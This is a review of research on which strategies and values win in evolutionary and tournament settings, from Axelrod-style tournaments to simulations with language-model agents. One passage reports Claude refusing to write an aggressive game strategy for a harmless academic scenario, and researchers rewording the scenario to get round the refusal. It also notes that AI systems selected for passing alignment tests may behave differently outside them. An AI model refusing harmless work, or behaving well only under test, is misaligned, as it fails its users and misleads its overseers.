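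No strategy led in more than one kind of tournament. Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05, a 16-state machine trained with noise, came closest to winning everywhere and was the only strategy in the top fifteen of all four lists. Like the leaders of the 272-strategy tournament, it had already trained against many of its opponents. Tit for Tat's median rank in the standard tournaments was 0.34, about a third of the way down the field.

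The rankings with noise depend heavily on how much noise the researchers allowed. The computer had drawn the chance of flipping each move from between 0 and 1. At 0.5, every strategy plays at random, and at 1, each does the opposite of what its designer intended. An earlier preprint, *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), ranked the strategies over this full range. Grumpy, which responds to the balance of cooperation and defection so far, came first. When Glynatsi and Knight kept only tournaments with noise below 0.5, MEM2 came first and none of the previous top fifteen stayed in the top fifteen.

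The published paper's main results include only tournaments with noise of 0.1 or less, and DBS comes first. The same data therefore produced three different winners under three different limits on noise. The published limit is the most sensible, but it leaves only about 1,150 tournaments with noise and 117 with both noise and a random ending.

The chance that a game ends after each round matters in a similar way. Always Defect had the second-best median over the full range of chances, which includes many games of one or two rounds, but it dropped out of the top fifteen when Glynatsi and colleagues kept only games where that chance was at most 0.1.

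In the study's standard tournaments, strategies that kept cooperating after mutual cooperation tended to rank higher, and those that cooperated after mutual defection tended to rank lower. Strategies that cooperated more often overall tended to rank higher in standard tournaments but lower in noisy ones. In most kinds of tournament, winners cooperated about as often as the average entrant.

Glynatsi and colleagues used these patterns to revise Axelrod's advice. They still recommend being nice when games are long or free of noise, but also being clever, a little envious, and ready to adapt to the other players. They advise retaliating readily in short games and being generous in noisy ones.

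The advice to be generous has the weakest support. Strategies that cooperated after being exploited tended to rank lower in all four kinds of tournament, including those with noise. The evidence for generosity comes more from the winning strategies, which typically forgave some defections and punished others.

Matching the average level of cooperation may also be a by-product of reciprocity. Tit for Tat does it almost automatically by copying its opponents, but it finished well below the leaders. A designer would probably gain little by setting an agent to cooperate 70 per cent of the time just because the others did.

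### Invading and resisting

A high rank in a tournament does not show whether a strategy can take over a population or keep others out. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, tested both abilities for every pair among 164 strategies. They ran the Moran process 1,000 times for each pair and starting mixture. The populations had 2 to 14 agents, each game lasted 200 rounds, and there was no mutation.

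The researchers tested how well a strategy invades by starting with a single newcomer using it, and how well it resists invasion by starting with a single opponent among residents using it. The table gives ranks out of 164.

| Strategy | Invading, 2 agents | Invading, 14 agents | Resisting, 14 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved FSM 16 | 31 | 1 | below 16 |
| Collective Strategy | 1 | 23 | 1 |
| TF1 | 7 | 46 | 2 |
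| Always Defect | 2 | 101 | 102 |
| Extortioner (ZD-Extort-4) | 16 | 145 | 117 |

In populations of 14 agents, a single Evolved FSM 16 newcomer took over 21 per cent of the time on average, compared with 7 per cent for a neutral mutant. Its median was only 7.9 per cent, so most of its advantage came from a minority of opponents. Against the rest, it did little better than a neutral mutant, as expected when both strategies cooperate throughout.

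The strategies that best resisted invasion used a handshake, an opening password like the Southampton team's. Collective Strategy cooperates once, defects once, and then cooperates only with opponents that did the same. It kept out a single newcomer 99.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 93 per cent for a neutral resident. Strategies with a handshake lose a few points at the start, but afterwards they give strangers almost no cooperation. They are better at holding a population than at entering one, because a lone invader has nobody to recognise.

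Unlike Collective Strategy, whose designers wrote its handshake deliberately, TF1 evolved one. Knight and colleagues trained this 16-state machine to take over populations in which it started with half the agents, and it evolved to open with two cooperations and a defection. A second machine, TF2, also evolved a handshake. A third, TF3, did not, and was better at invading but worse at resisting invasion than the other two. Machines trained to maximise points did not evolve handshakes.

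The agents that take over under this kind of selection may therefore cooperate fully with each other and defect against nearly everyone else. The populations were small, with at most 14 agents, but the rankings changed little above the very smallest sizes.

### Friendly rivals

Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, found the strongest candidate for combining these strengths by searching for strategies that are both partners and rivals. A partner cooperates fully with its own kind and prevents opponents from profiting by defecting. A rival never scores less than its opponent in the long run. Tit for Tat is both only if nobody makes mistakes.

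In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with rare mistakes, no deterministic strategy that remembers only one round can both sustain cooperation with a copy of itself and ensure that no opponent outscores it. Eight of the 65,536 strategies that remember two rounds can do both. Among the 18 quintillion that remember three rounds, Murase and Baek found about 7 trillion, or one in 2.6 million. About 4.3 trillion of these also outscore unconditional cooperators, which stops those cooperators from spreading through the population by chance.

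One strategy, called CAPRI, is notable because people can understand its rules. It cooperates while both players cooperate. If it defects by mistake, it accepts punishment and keeps cooperating, and if its opponent defects, it punishes once. It also uses certain opportunities to restore cooperation after mutual defection, and in every other situation it defects. When one of two CAPRI players defects by mistake, the other defects in the next round, and then both cooperate again.

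Murase and Baek proved that any mutant has at most a 1/N chance of taking over a population of N friendly rivals. Mutants cannot beat the residents head to head, earn more from them than the residents earn from each other, or earn more among themselves than full cooperation would give them. The result holds for any population size and any strength of selection.

In simulations with 10 million mutations, CAPRI was the most common single strategy across almost every combination of population size, error rate and benefit of cooperation tested. This is much better evidence of robustness than one tournament win, but the result depends on several assumptions.

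The guarantees apply to endless games in which early rounds do not affect the average. In the ten-round example, a CAPRI player that starts by cooperating would lose to Always Defect 9 points to 14, just as Tit for Tat does. The 1/N limit is exactly a neutral mutant's chance of taking over. A population of friendly rivals could therefore drift to another strategy that is easier to invade, and the proof does not rule out the cycles that García and van Veelen describe.

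CAPRI also had help getting started, because one mutation in a hundred introduced it even though it is one of 18 quintillion strategies with a three-round memory. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* examines whether natural selection can reach strategies that researchers construct in this way. The other mutants in the main simulations responded only to the opponent's last move. They did not include trained machines or strategies with handshakes, and the 195-strategy tournaments used a software version that predates CAPRI.

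CAPRI can do poorly even against a simple opponent. Suppose it is cooperating with Tit for Tat, which then defects by accident. CAPRI punishes it by defecting once and returns to cooperation, but Tit for Tat copies the punishment. Under its rules, CAPRI responds to this second defection by continuing to defect, and within a few rounds both players are stuck defecting. A mistake by CAPRI restores cooperation, but another mistake by Tit for Tat does not. If mistakes are rare and equally likely for both, the players spend half their time cooperating and half defecting, and average 2 points per round. Two Tit for Tat players average 2.25, and two CAPRI players average almost 3.

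This weakness helps CAPRI once it is common, because Tit for Tat players cannot do well among its users. But it would hurt CAPRI in a tournament like Axelrod's, where many programs resembled Tit for Tat. A developer who controls every agent in a system could install CAPRI in all of them and expect cooperation to survive occasional errors, but would have much less reason to choose it for a single agent released among other people's.

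## Can selection tell one set of values from another?

CAPRI, like every other winner so far, is a rule for choosing moves. A designer who wants to know which values prevail has to infer those values from the moves, and cannot use scores to distinguish between values that lead to the same moves.

The table shows what three agents can each expect to score for themselves in the ten-round example if they know their partner's strategy. An egoist wants as many points as possible for itself. A utilitarian wants to maximize the two players' combined points. A reciprocator wants to treat others as they last treated it, and gives strangers the benefit of the doubt.

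| Own score against | Tit for Tat | Always Cooperate | Always Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| Utilitarian | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Reciprocator | 30 | 30 | 9 |

Against Tit for Tat, all three cooperate in every round, though the egoist does so only because defecting would lower its score in later rounds. If their scores come entirely from such games, which of them becomes common depends only on chance. A run in which the utilitarians took over would not be evidence that caring about others is an advantage.

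The three agents behave differently from one another with other partners. The egoist exploits unconditional cooperators. The utilitarian cooperates with a constant defector and scores nothing, because the defector's 5 points are a higher total than the 2 points they would earn together if both defected. No one could have predicted either result from the agents' scores against Tit for Tat alone.

### Choosing by one standard, reproducing by another

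The indirect evolutionary approach, a model from economics, separates an agent's values from its fitness. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, credit it to Güth and Yaari (1992). Each agent has preferences over the outcomes of a game and chooses the move that best satisfies them, given what it expects its partner to do. The outcome determines both players' fitness, and fitness alone determines how many copies each player leaves. The copies inherit the player's preferences, not its moves. An agent that values fairness therefore leaves more copies only if its fairness raises its fitness. In Güth and Yaari's game, players knew each other's preferences, and a preference for reciprocity was evolutionarily stable.

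Suppose agents in a large population play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Egoists care about their own points, so they always defect. Loyalists want to cooperate only with other loyalists. Let q be the loyalists' share of the population.

If agents meet at random and can see each other's types, loyalists cooperate with each other and defect against egoists. When loyalists make up a share q of the population, they average 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, points, while egoists always get 1. Loyalists therefore spread from any starting share. At 10 per cent of the population, for example, they average 1.2 points.

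If agents can't see each other's types, loyalists might cooperate with everyone to avoid letting down one of their own. When the share of loyalists is q, they average 3q points and egoists average 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Egoists are ahead at every share, even when nine agents in ten are loyalists (4.6 points to 2.7), so the loyalists die out. If loyalists instead defected against everyone, nobody would cooperate, and they would score the same as egoists, so their values might survive by luck.

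Assortment can rescue them. Keep the types hidden, but let a fraction r of each agent's games be with its own type and the rest with agents picked at random. A loyalist now averages 3(r + (1 − r)q) and an egoist averages 1 + 4(1 − r)q, so loyalists do better when

3r − 1 > (1 − r)q

Loyalists can invade when they are rare (q close to 0) if r is above 1/3. Once they are common (q close to 1), they can keep egoists out only if r is above 1/2. When r is between 1/3 and 1/2, the two types coexist. At r = 0.4, for example, the population settles at one-third loyalists, and both types average 1.8 points.

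The loyalists have the same values in all of these cases. Whether they take over, share the population or vanish depends on what agents can see and whom they meet, so their success or failure is weak evidence about the merit of loyalty.

Values also count as visible only if agents can see the values themselves, rather than a marker that others can copy. An impostor that looks like a loyalist but defects earns 5 points from every loyalist it meets, while loyalists earn 3 from each other. The same problem arose in the models with coloured tags when separate genes controlled an agent's tag and its behaviour.

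Hiding agents' moral types does not always hurt the more generous ones. In the language-model simulation in *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), agents that helped everyone survived in four of the eight runs with visible types and in all four runs with hidden types. The paper's explanation is that unconditional helpers lose nothing by mistaking someone's type. That is plausible, but twelve runs are too few to rule out luck.

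### What visible values can gain

A visible preference helps its owner by changing what other agents do. *Recent Developments in Evolution*, a set of lecture slides, describes such preferences as a form of commitment. If opponents respond to everyone in the same way, the agent that acts most like a fitness maximiser scores highest, and other preferences can only lower an agent's score.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved that this advantage is very general. When preferences are visible, in almost every game they consider and for almost every way a player's aims can depart from its fitness, some departure increases fitness, so selection will not remove it. A player with slightly distorted aims makes a slightly wrong choice, which barely lowers its payoff because payoffs are nearly flat around the best choice. But the distortion also changes the opponent's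 reaction, which was not already the best one for the player, so even a small change in it can bring a real gain.

One of their examples could describe two rival firms choosing how much to produce. If the firms choose x and y, the first earns (a − by − x)x and the second earns the same with x and y exchanged. With a = 10 and b = 0.5, two accurate firms each choose 4 and earn 16. If one firm is visibly overconfident, believing that every unit brings in 0.5 more than it does, it raises its output to 4.27 and its rival cuts back to 3.93. The overconfident firm then earns 16.07, while the accurate one earns 15.47.

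Overconfidence therefore spreads. Heifetz and colleagues calculate that it settles at

b²a ÷ (4 + 2b − b²)

which is about 0.53 here. By then both firms produce 4.21 and earn about 15.5, less than they earned when neither was overconfident. Selection has filled the population with a mistaken belief that leaves everyone worse off.

The theorem applies only if players choose from a continuous range of actions and settle on definite choices away from the ends of that range, every degree of distortion is present at the start, and types that earn more grow at the expense of those that earn less. It does not establish whether the useful distortion will be altruism, spite or something else.

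A one-round prisoner's dilemma does not meet these conditions, because with only two moves a slight distortion changes nobody's choice. Heifetz and colleagues also exclude infinitely repeated games, where the folk theorem allows so many equilibria that nobody can predict which one a small distortion would lead to. For symmetric games with a limited number of moves, they cite Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), who found that fitness maximisers are not secure at a symmetric equilibrium with a lower payoff than the best symmetric outcome. Mutual defection gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation gives each player 3, and the loyalists exploit that difference.

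Another objection to reading these results as victories for values is that the same behaviour can arise without the values. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton point out in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* that indirect models usually assume that agents play an equilibrium of the game as their own preferences define it, which artificially restricts the strategies they can use. A program that cooperates with loyalists on sight and defects against everyone else would score just as well as a loyalist without having any preferences. If the entrant pool includes such programs, selection favours the behaviour, whether or not a preference produces it.

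### What hidden values can gain

When agents cannot see each other's preferences, selection constrains behaviour tightly. Ely and Yilankaya (2001), in *Nash equilibrium and the evolution of preferences*, studied a population whose members meet at random and are selected according to the fitness of their actions. They proved that the overall pattern of play must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in which fitness is the payoff. Dekel and colleagues extended this work and found that any equilibrium in which every departure lowers an agent's fitness can be stable.

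The only equilibrium in the one-round prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. An egoist, an agent that wants to outscore its partner, and an agent that regards cooperation as a sin all defect, and each earns 1 point. The theorem therefore predicts what the survivors will do, but not their reasons for doing it.

Alger and Weibull kept preferences hidden but allowed assortment. They found that selection favours agents they call homo moralis, who partly want to do well for themselves and partly want to act as they would wish everyone to act. Write π(x, y) for the fitness from playing x against y. Homo moralis maximises

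(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

where κ is the degree of morality, from 0 to 1. The second term is what x would earn if the partner played x too. An agent with κ = 0 is an ordinary egoist. At κ = 1 the agent ignores what its partner is doing and picks the strategy that would be best if both used it, an idea that Alger and Weibull connect to Immanuel Kant's rule of acting only on principles one could will for everyone.

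Their main theorem concerns a large population that meets in pairs, with one rare newcomer type at a time. Let σ be the assortment a rare newcomer faces, meaning the probability that it meets its own kind. If homo moralis with κ = σ has a single best reply to its own equilibrium strategies, it is evolutionarily stable against every type that behaves differently. This is because the residents already play the strategy that would earn a newcomer the most at that level of assortment, so the newcomer can at best equal them. If the possible newcomers include agents committed to each strategy, then any type that settles on one strategy that no homo moralis with κ = σ would settle on can be invaded.

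Their formula for the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, gives these rates of cooperation for agents who can randomise.

| Degree of morality | Chance of cooperating |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1/2 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 87.5% |
| 2/3 or more | 100% |

These thresholds differ from the loyalists' 1/3 and 1/2 because that contest admitted only agents that always cooperate or always defect. At an assortment of 0.6, a population that always cooperates earns 3 points per game and keeps out agents that always defect, which earn 2.6. But a newcomer that cooperates five times in six earns about 3.02 and can spread. Even when chance plays no part, which values survive depends on which agents are allowed to enter.

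Alger and Weibull state that selection cannot separate types that behave alike. They note that if the set of possible types is rich enough, no type is stable against all the others, because some newcomers will always act exactly as the residents do and earn the same payoff.

An example about business partnerships illustrates how large a difference in values selection can miss. Suppose 40 students in a class of 100, on average, absorb a new teaching about business ethics, and half of all graduates go into partnership with a classmate. Assortment is then about 0.2. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with a degree of morality of 0 and of 0.2 both defect every time, so selection favors neither over the other.

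The same two agents behave differently in a game where chance makes one player rich and the other poor, and the rich player may give money away. If the rich player has 100 units, the poor one has 8, and fitness rises with the logarithm of wealth, the egoist gives nothing and the agent with a morality of 0.2 gives 10 units. A fully moral agent would give 46, leaving the two equal. A developer who selects AI systems for passing alignment tests could be just as unsure how they will behave outside those tests.

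In the prisoner's dilemma, altruism is even harder to tell from morality. An altruist who adds 0.6 of its partner's points to its own when judging an outcome cooperates 87.5 per cent of the time with others of its kind in the symmetric equilibrium, just as homo moralis does. The two match at every weight, although the altruist cares about another agent's welfare and homo moralis cares about what would happen if everyone acted alike.

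In an example that Ariel Rubinstein suggested to Alger and Weibull, altruistic and fully moral people act differently. Two players each choose A or B. If they choose the same letter, both get nothing. Otherwise the one who chose A gets 2 and the one who chose B gets 1. In a country where everyone plays A, an altruistic or egoistic visitor plays B, earning 1 and giving the host 2. A fully moral visitor reasons that if everyone always played B, nobody would earn anything, and so tosses a coin. On average the visitor then gets 0.5 and the host gets 1, half of what each gets when the visitor is selfish.

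The theory also gives little reason to expect selection to produce one set of values that an agent applies everywhere. Alger and Weibull point out that if people can tell kinds of interaction apart, selection will produce a separate degree of morality for each. The same person could be highly moral within the family and quite selfish in the market. If agents can recognise groups, selection in their model can favour morality towards insiders and none towards outsiders. Testing agents in more games would expose more differences between them, but a developer hoping to find a general concern for others might find a collection of local habits instead.

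### Learning from moral rewards

The economists' agents start with defined preferences and always choose the action that best satisfies them. Computer scientists have built agents that must instead learn how to act from rewards based on moral theories, so researchers can check what behaviour a reward named after a moral theory actually produces.

*Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) compares six kinds of learner that differ only in their rewards. Each learner keeps a running estimate of how much reward each move will bring after each possible outcome of the previous round. It starts by moving at random and gradually shifts to the moves with the highest estimates.

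| Learner | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own points |
| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together |
| Deontological (rule-based) | −5 for defecting against a partner that has just cooperated, otherwise 0 |
| Virtue-equality | Up to 1, depending on how equal the two players' points are |
| Virtue-kindness | 5 for cooperating |
| Virtue-mixed | Equality and kindness, weighted equally |

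Tennant and colleagues tried every pairing of the six, including each with a copy of itself, in three games. They ran each pairing 100 times, for 10,000 rounds each time. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player scored 4 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 1 for being exploited.

In that game, the selfish learner came to defect against everyone. By the end of training, the utilitarian, rule-based, kindness and mixed learners always cooperated, even with the selfish learner, which exploited them every time. The equality learner ended in mutual defection in every run against the selfish learner and in half the runs against itself, and it exploited the other moral learners in 15 to 20 per cent of runs. Equality alone gives it no reason to prefer a round in which both players get 3 to one in which both get 2. With much longer training it slowly became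 cooperative, so some of its defection was a result of stopping the experiment early.

The agents in this study did not reproduce, but we can work out what would happen if points decided which ones did. Against any of the four unconditional cooperators, a selfish learner earns 4 and a cooperator earns 3. Against a selfish learner, another selfish learner earns 2 and a cooperator earns 1. Under random matching, the selfish type is therefore one point ahead whatever the mixture, and all four moral types would disappear together. Without the selfish learner, the four would tie, and any of them could take over by luck.

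Changing one payoff would separate the utilitarian and kindness learners, which looked equally good in the original game. If exploiting a cooperator earned 6 points instead of 4, one-sided defection would produce 7 points in total and mutual cooperation only 6. (This would no longer be a standard prisoner's dilemma, because taking turns at exploitation would beat mutual cooperation.) A utilitarian learner would then defect against a kindness learner, which would go on cooperating. The utilitarian learner would earn 6 points a round and its partner 1.

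The rewards also differ in how well their names fit. The utilitarian reward depends on what happens to the partner, so a change in the consequences can change the agent's choice. This is reasonably close to a value system in a very small world. "Kindness" is mostly a label for a fixed strategy, because the agent is rewarded for the move called "cooperate" and would keep choosing it even if cooperating started to harm the partner.

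Once a selfish partner has settled into defecting, both moves earn the rule-based learner a reward of 0, so nothing it learns can favour cooperation. It cooperates anyway, probably because of how the program chooses between two moves with equal estimates. If so, the cooperation reported for the learner's moral theory comes from a programming default.

Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that their agents greatly simplify ethical systems. Their other two games also show how much a learner's apparent character depends on the game. In the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation gives both players their highest payoff, the selfish learner cooperated with the four reliable cooperators in more than 55 per cent of runs, compared with none in the prisoner's dilemma. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found a similar effect in language-model agents, which cooperated less in a prisoner's dilemma than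 in a game about contributing to a common fund.

Forced pairing also prevents the moral learners from avoiding the selfish one. In a later paper, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi put learners with different moral rewards into mixed populations and let them choose partners. Some moral types then steered selfish agents towards cooperating. Partner choice works much like assortment, so this fits the loyalists' example, in which the same cooperators failed or spread depending on whom they met. The selfish agents' behaviour changed, but they were still rewarded only for points.

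### Evolving to survive

Some simulations let selection act on agents with explicit moral traits. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022) gives each agent numerical values for virtues such as courage and generosity, in fixed populations of 100. Among agents that could not learn, the most self-sacrificing died more often and left fewer offspring. After 1,000 steps, the average values were −0.45 for courage and −0.28 for generosity. Selection could distinguish these virtues because acting on them was dangerous. It would not have affected a form of courage that never put an agent at risk.

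Waldner and Miikkulainen (2025), in *The Odyssey of the Fittest*, tested whether agents built to survive would also behave ethically. The agents play a text adventure that the language model GPT-4o writes as they play. Each scene offers four choices, and GPT-4o determines which are fatal and gives each an ethics score. A table guides the scoring, with love at 100, altruism at 98, neutrality at 50, fear at 30, and selfishness and cruelty at 0.

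The experiment compared three players: a neural network whose wiring and connection strengths evolved through mutation and selection, using a method called NEAT; a network trained by a standard statistical technique; and GPT-4o itself. The game ran in three stages of 500 scenes each, at danger levels of 2, 5 and 8 out of 10, with 25 generations of evolution after each stage. Another 300 scenes then tested the players across all danger levels.

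The ethics scores of the players' choices fell as danger rose. The correlation was −0.74 for the trained network, −0.88 for GPT-4o and −0.94 for the evolved network, though the last was not statistically significant. Waldner and Miikkulainen conclude that the agents trade ethics for survival and that selecting for survival inherently increases the risk of unethical behaviour.

Their own description of the game suggests a less dramatic reading. They told GPT-4o that the more dangerous a scene was, the harder it should generally be to act ethically and stay alive. The scenes it wrote followed those instructions:

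| Danger level | Average ethics score of survivable choices | Average ethics score of fatal choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

Any player that got better at picking choices that let it survive would look kind at level 2 and less kind at level 8, even if its values had not changed. The scoring adds to this effect because Waldner and Miikkulainen meant self-preserving behaviour to score low, so an agent that saves itself loses ethics marks partly for doing so.

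A network's fitness in this study was its accuracy in predicting which choices in 30 sampled past scenes were survivable. The networks did not compete for survival, food or space, and none gained anything by harming another. Within each round of evolution, the correlation between fitness and ethics was between −0.03 and 0.03, and was never statistically significant. Better predictors were no less ethical than worse ones, which is evidence against the claim that selection itself pushed ethics down.

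Another model, GPT-4o, scored the choices for ethics. The networks received these scores as part of their information about past scenes, but a higher score did not increase a network's fitness, so the experiment never set an agent that cared about ethics against one that did not. It does support the narrower warning that if a designer rewards only survival, ethical conduct will last only as long as the environment happens to make it safe. Waldner and Miikkulainen propose to reward ethics directly in future versions, alone or together with survival, so that selection would at least act on the ethics score. Even then, an agent that wanted a high score from GPT-4o and an agent that wanted to help people could make the same choices in every scene.

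## What have competitions among language-model agents found?

The players in older tournaments followed rules that a person or a training algorithm had fixed beforehand. A language model can work out how to play from a plain-language instruction such as "be cooperative". Some researchers have the model choose every move during the game. Others have it write a complete strategy in advance, which then runs as a program. The second method comes close to a competition between dispositions, because the instruction spreads or dies out and the model only fills in the details.

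### Models that choose every move

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Six began with 24 agents: two copies each of ten classic programs, two of a Google model and two of an OpenAI model. In each of five phases, every agent played every other and high scorers multiplied. Before each move, the models received the history of the game, the chance that each round would be the last, and an instruction to maximise their total score.

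The basic models were Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the advanced ones were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. The percentages in the first column are the chance that a game ended after each round.

| Run | Gemini cooperated | OpenAI model cooperated | Gemini agents at the end | OpenAI agents at the end | Most common at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% | 2 | 2 | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift (6) |
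| Basic, 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% | 2 | 2 | Tit for Tat (3) |
| Advanced, 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 2 | 3 | Bayesian (7) |
| Advanced, 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | 2 | 2 | All tied (2) |
| Advanced, 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | 16 | 0 | Gemini (16) |
| Advanced, 10%, with a random player added each phase | 84.4% | 87.3% | 3 | 2 | Bayesian and Generous Tit for Tat (4 each) |

(The Bayesian program guesses which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best reply.)

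In the 75 per cent run, games lasted 1.33 rounds on average, too short for retaliation to matter. Gemini almost always defected and grew from two agents to sixteen, while the OpenAI model almost always cooperated and had died out by the third phase. The only other survivor was Suspicious Tit for Tat, which opens by defecting. These two types defect against each other nearly all the time, so the final population scored about 1 point per agent per round, a third of what a population of cooperators would have scored.

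The OpenAI model played badly by the standard it had been given. It explained one move by writing that cooperating could build trust if the game went on, but after any round the chance of another was only one in four. Every model was given the same goal, so this run compares how well they pursued it and provides little evidence about which goals would prevail.

The evidence about how the models behave is better than the evidence about which of them spreads. Payne and Alloui-Cros collected almost 32,000 decisions, and the OpenAI model cooperated more than Gemini in every run. But they ran each condition only once, and many of the final counts differ by a single agent. They recommend Gemini for uncertain times partly because, in the run with added random players, it finished with four agents to OpenAI's two, but their table of populations lists only three for Gemini.

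Two of the runs show how much luck was involved. The advanced 10 per cent run and the run with added random players started with the same population under the same rules, so their first phases were effectively two trials of the same experiment. The Bayesian program doubled to four agents after the first trial and stayed at two after the second.

In the last tournament, Claude 3 Haiku joined the two advanced models, the Bayesian program and a random player, with four copies of each. All three language models cooperated in more than 92 per cent of their moves. Gemini and the Bayesian program finished with six agents each, Claude with five and the OpenAI model with three. Gemini cooperated more here than in any other run. Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute this to Gemini recognising that its opponents were capable, but it also faced fewer uncooperative programs, which alone would raise the cooperation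 rate of any player that reciprocates.

### Stability and rounding

In the advanced 25 per cent run, all twelve types, including the one that moves at random, had two agents in every phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this chance of ending an "Equilibrium Sweet Spot", which they describe as punishing naive strategies while still letting cooperation last.

The update rule suggests a less interesting explanation. The number of agents of each type in the next phase starts from

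current number × (own score ÷ average score)²

where scores are points per move and the average gives every type equal weight. The computer then rounds to a whole number. A type with two agents stays at two if the formula gives anything between 1.5 and 2.5, which happens whenever its score is between about 0.87 and 1.12 times the average. The best type could therefore outscore the worst by 29 per cent in every phase without either of them gaining or losing an agent.

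With 200 agents of each type instead of two, a type that scored 10 per cent above average would have grown to 242 in one phase, before the adjustment that keeps the total constant, whereas a type with two agents is rounded back to two. The population could therefore have stayed the same because the strategies were balanced or because rounding hid steady selection.

Rounding can also exaggerate success. If rounding leaves the population short of 24 agents, the computer fills every vacant place with copies of the top scorer. A type that leads by a tiny margin can gain several agents this way, while the type just behind it gains none. Keeping fractional shares, as Axelrod did in his ecological simulation, would avoid both problems.

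This matters for the broader claim that populations are most stable when games are of medium length. Populations changed least in the two runs with a 25 per cent chance of ending, by one agent in the basic run and none in the advanced run. With changes this small, we cannot tell whether the populations were stable or the measurement was too coarse to show how they changed.

### Cooperation under pressure

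*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) describes a richer world, a grid where sixteen agents, all run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could gather food, move, trade, rest, train or attack. Each agent used up a fixed amount of food every turn and died if it ran out. Raising that amount made survival harder.

| Food cost per turn | Trades | Attacks | Turns played | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
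| 2 (first run) | 11 | 76 | 60 | 3 |
| 2 (second run) | 12 | 85 | 60 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 60 | 2 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 60 | 2 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 58 | 1 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 20 | 1 |

Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation peaks at medium pressure, as human performance does under moderate stress. The peak comes from a single run with 29 trades. A cost of 4 produced no more trades than a cost of 2, and every cost above 2 had only one run.

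The drop in trading at costs above the peak also depends on whether one counts total trades or trades per turn. At a cost of 7, the agents made 8 trades in 20 turns, or 0.40 per turn, compared with 0.48 at the peak and about 0.19 at the lowest cost. The surviving agents traded nearly as often as at the peak, but the game ended sooner. An environment that kills its agents quickly will produce few total trades even if the agents cooperate a great deal while they are alive.

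In a further run, where survival was easy but agents had to persuade others to reproduce with them, there were no attacks. That run also had a smaller grid, a shorter game and new actions such as sending messages, so it cannot show on its own which change stopped the violence.

The main experiment involved almost no selection, because nothing carried over from one game to the next. It supports the narrower point that the same model can look peaceful or violent depending on how many resources the designer makes agents use to stay alive. The designer makes this choice before any dispositions compete, as with the damage setting in the large ecological worlds.

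### Models that write strategies to order

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) simulated a competition between aggressive, cooperative and neutral dispositions. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 25 strategies of each kind for the iterated prisoner's dilemma. ChatGPT-4o then translated all the strategies from prose into code. Each agent in the simulation had a disposition but no fixed strategy, and for every match it drew at random one of the 25 strategies written for its disposition.

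Willis and colleagues used three styles of prompt. The default prompt described the game directly. The "refine" prompt added a step in which the model criticised and rewrote its strategy. The "prose" prompt described a situation with the same structure, such as a trade negotiation, and only later asked the model to adapt its plan to the game. The wording of a scenario affected which strategies could enter the competition. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for an early scenario about academics who could share or hide their findings, so they changed the academics to commercial engineers.

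Twelve agents then competed in a Moran process, with matches of 1,000 rounds, until one disposition had taken over. Some populations started with four agents of each disposition, and others with eight aggressive agents and two of each remaining disposition. In the noisy versions, each move had a 10 per cent chance of being flipped. The table gives the percentage of 100 runs in which the aggressive disposition took over.

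| Model and prompt | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, default | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4o, refine | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| ChatGPT-4o, prose | 13% | 23% | 35% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refine | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prose | 14% | 17% | 41% | 61% |
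| Expected by luck alone | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

When cooperative, neutral and aggressive agents started in equal numbers without noise, the aggressive agents took over less often than chance would predict in all six cases. Cooperative agents took over in 38 to 53 per cent of runs and neutral agents in 33 to 49 per cent. The difference between those two means little, because the models wrote much the same strategies for both. With the default prompt, cooperative and neutral strategies cooperated with each other in about 99 per cent of moves or more. The equal start therefore gave two-thirds of the places to agents that behaved cooperatively.

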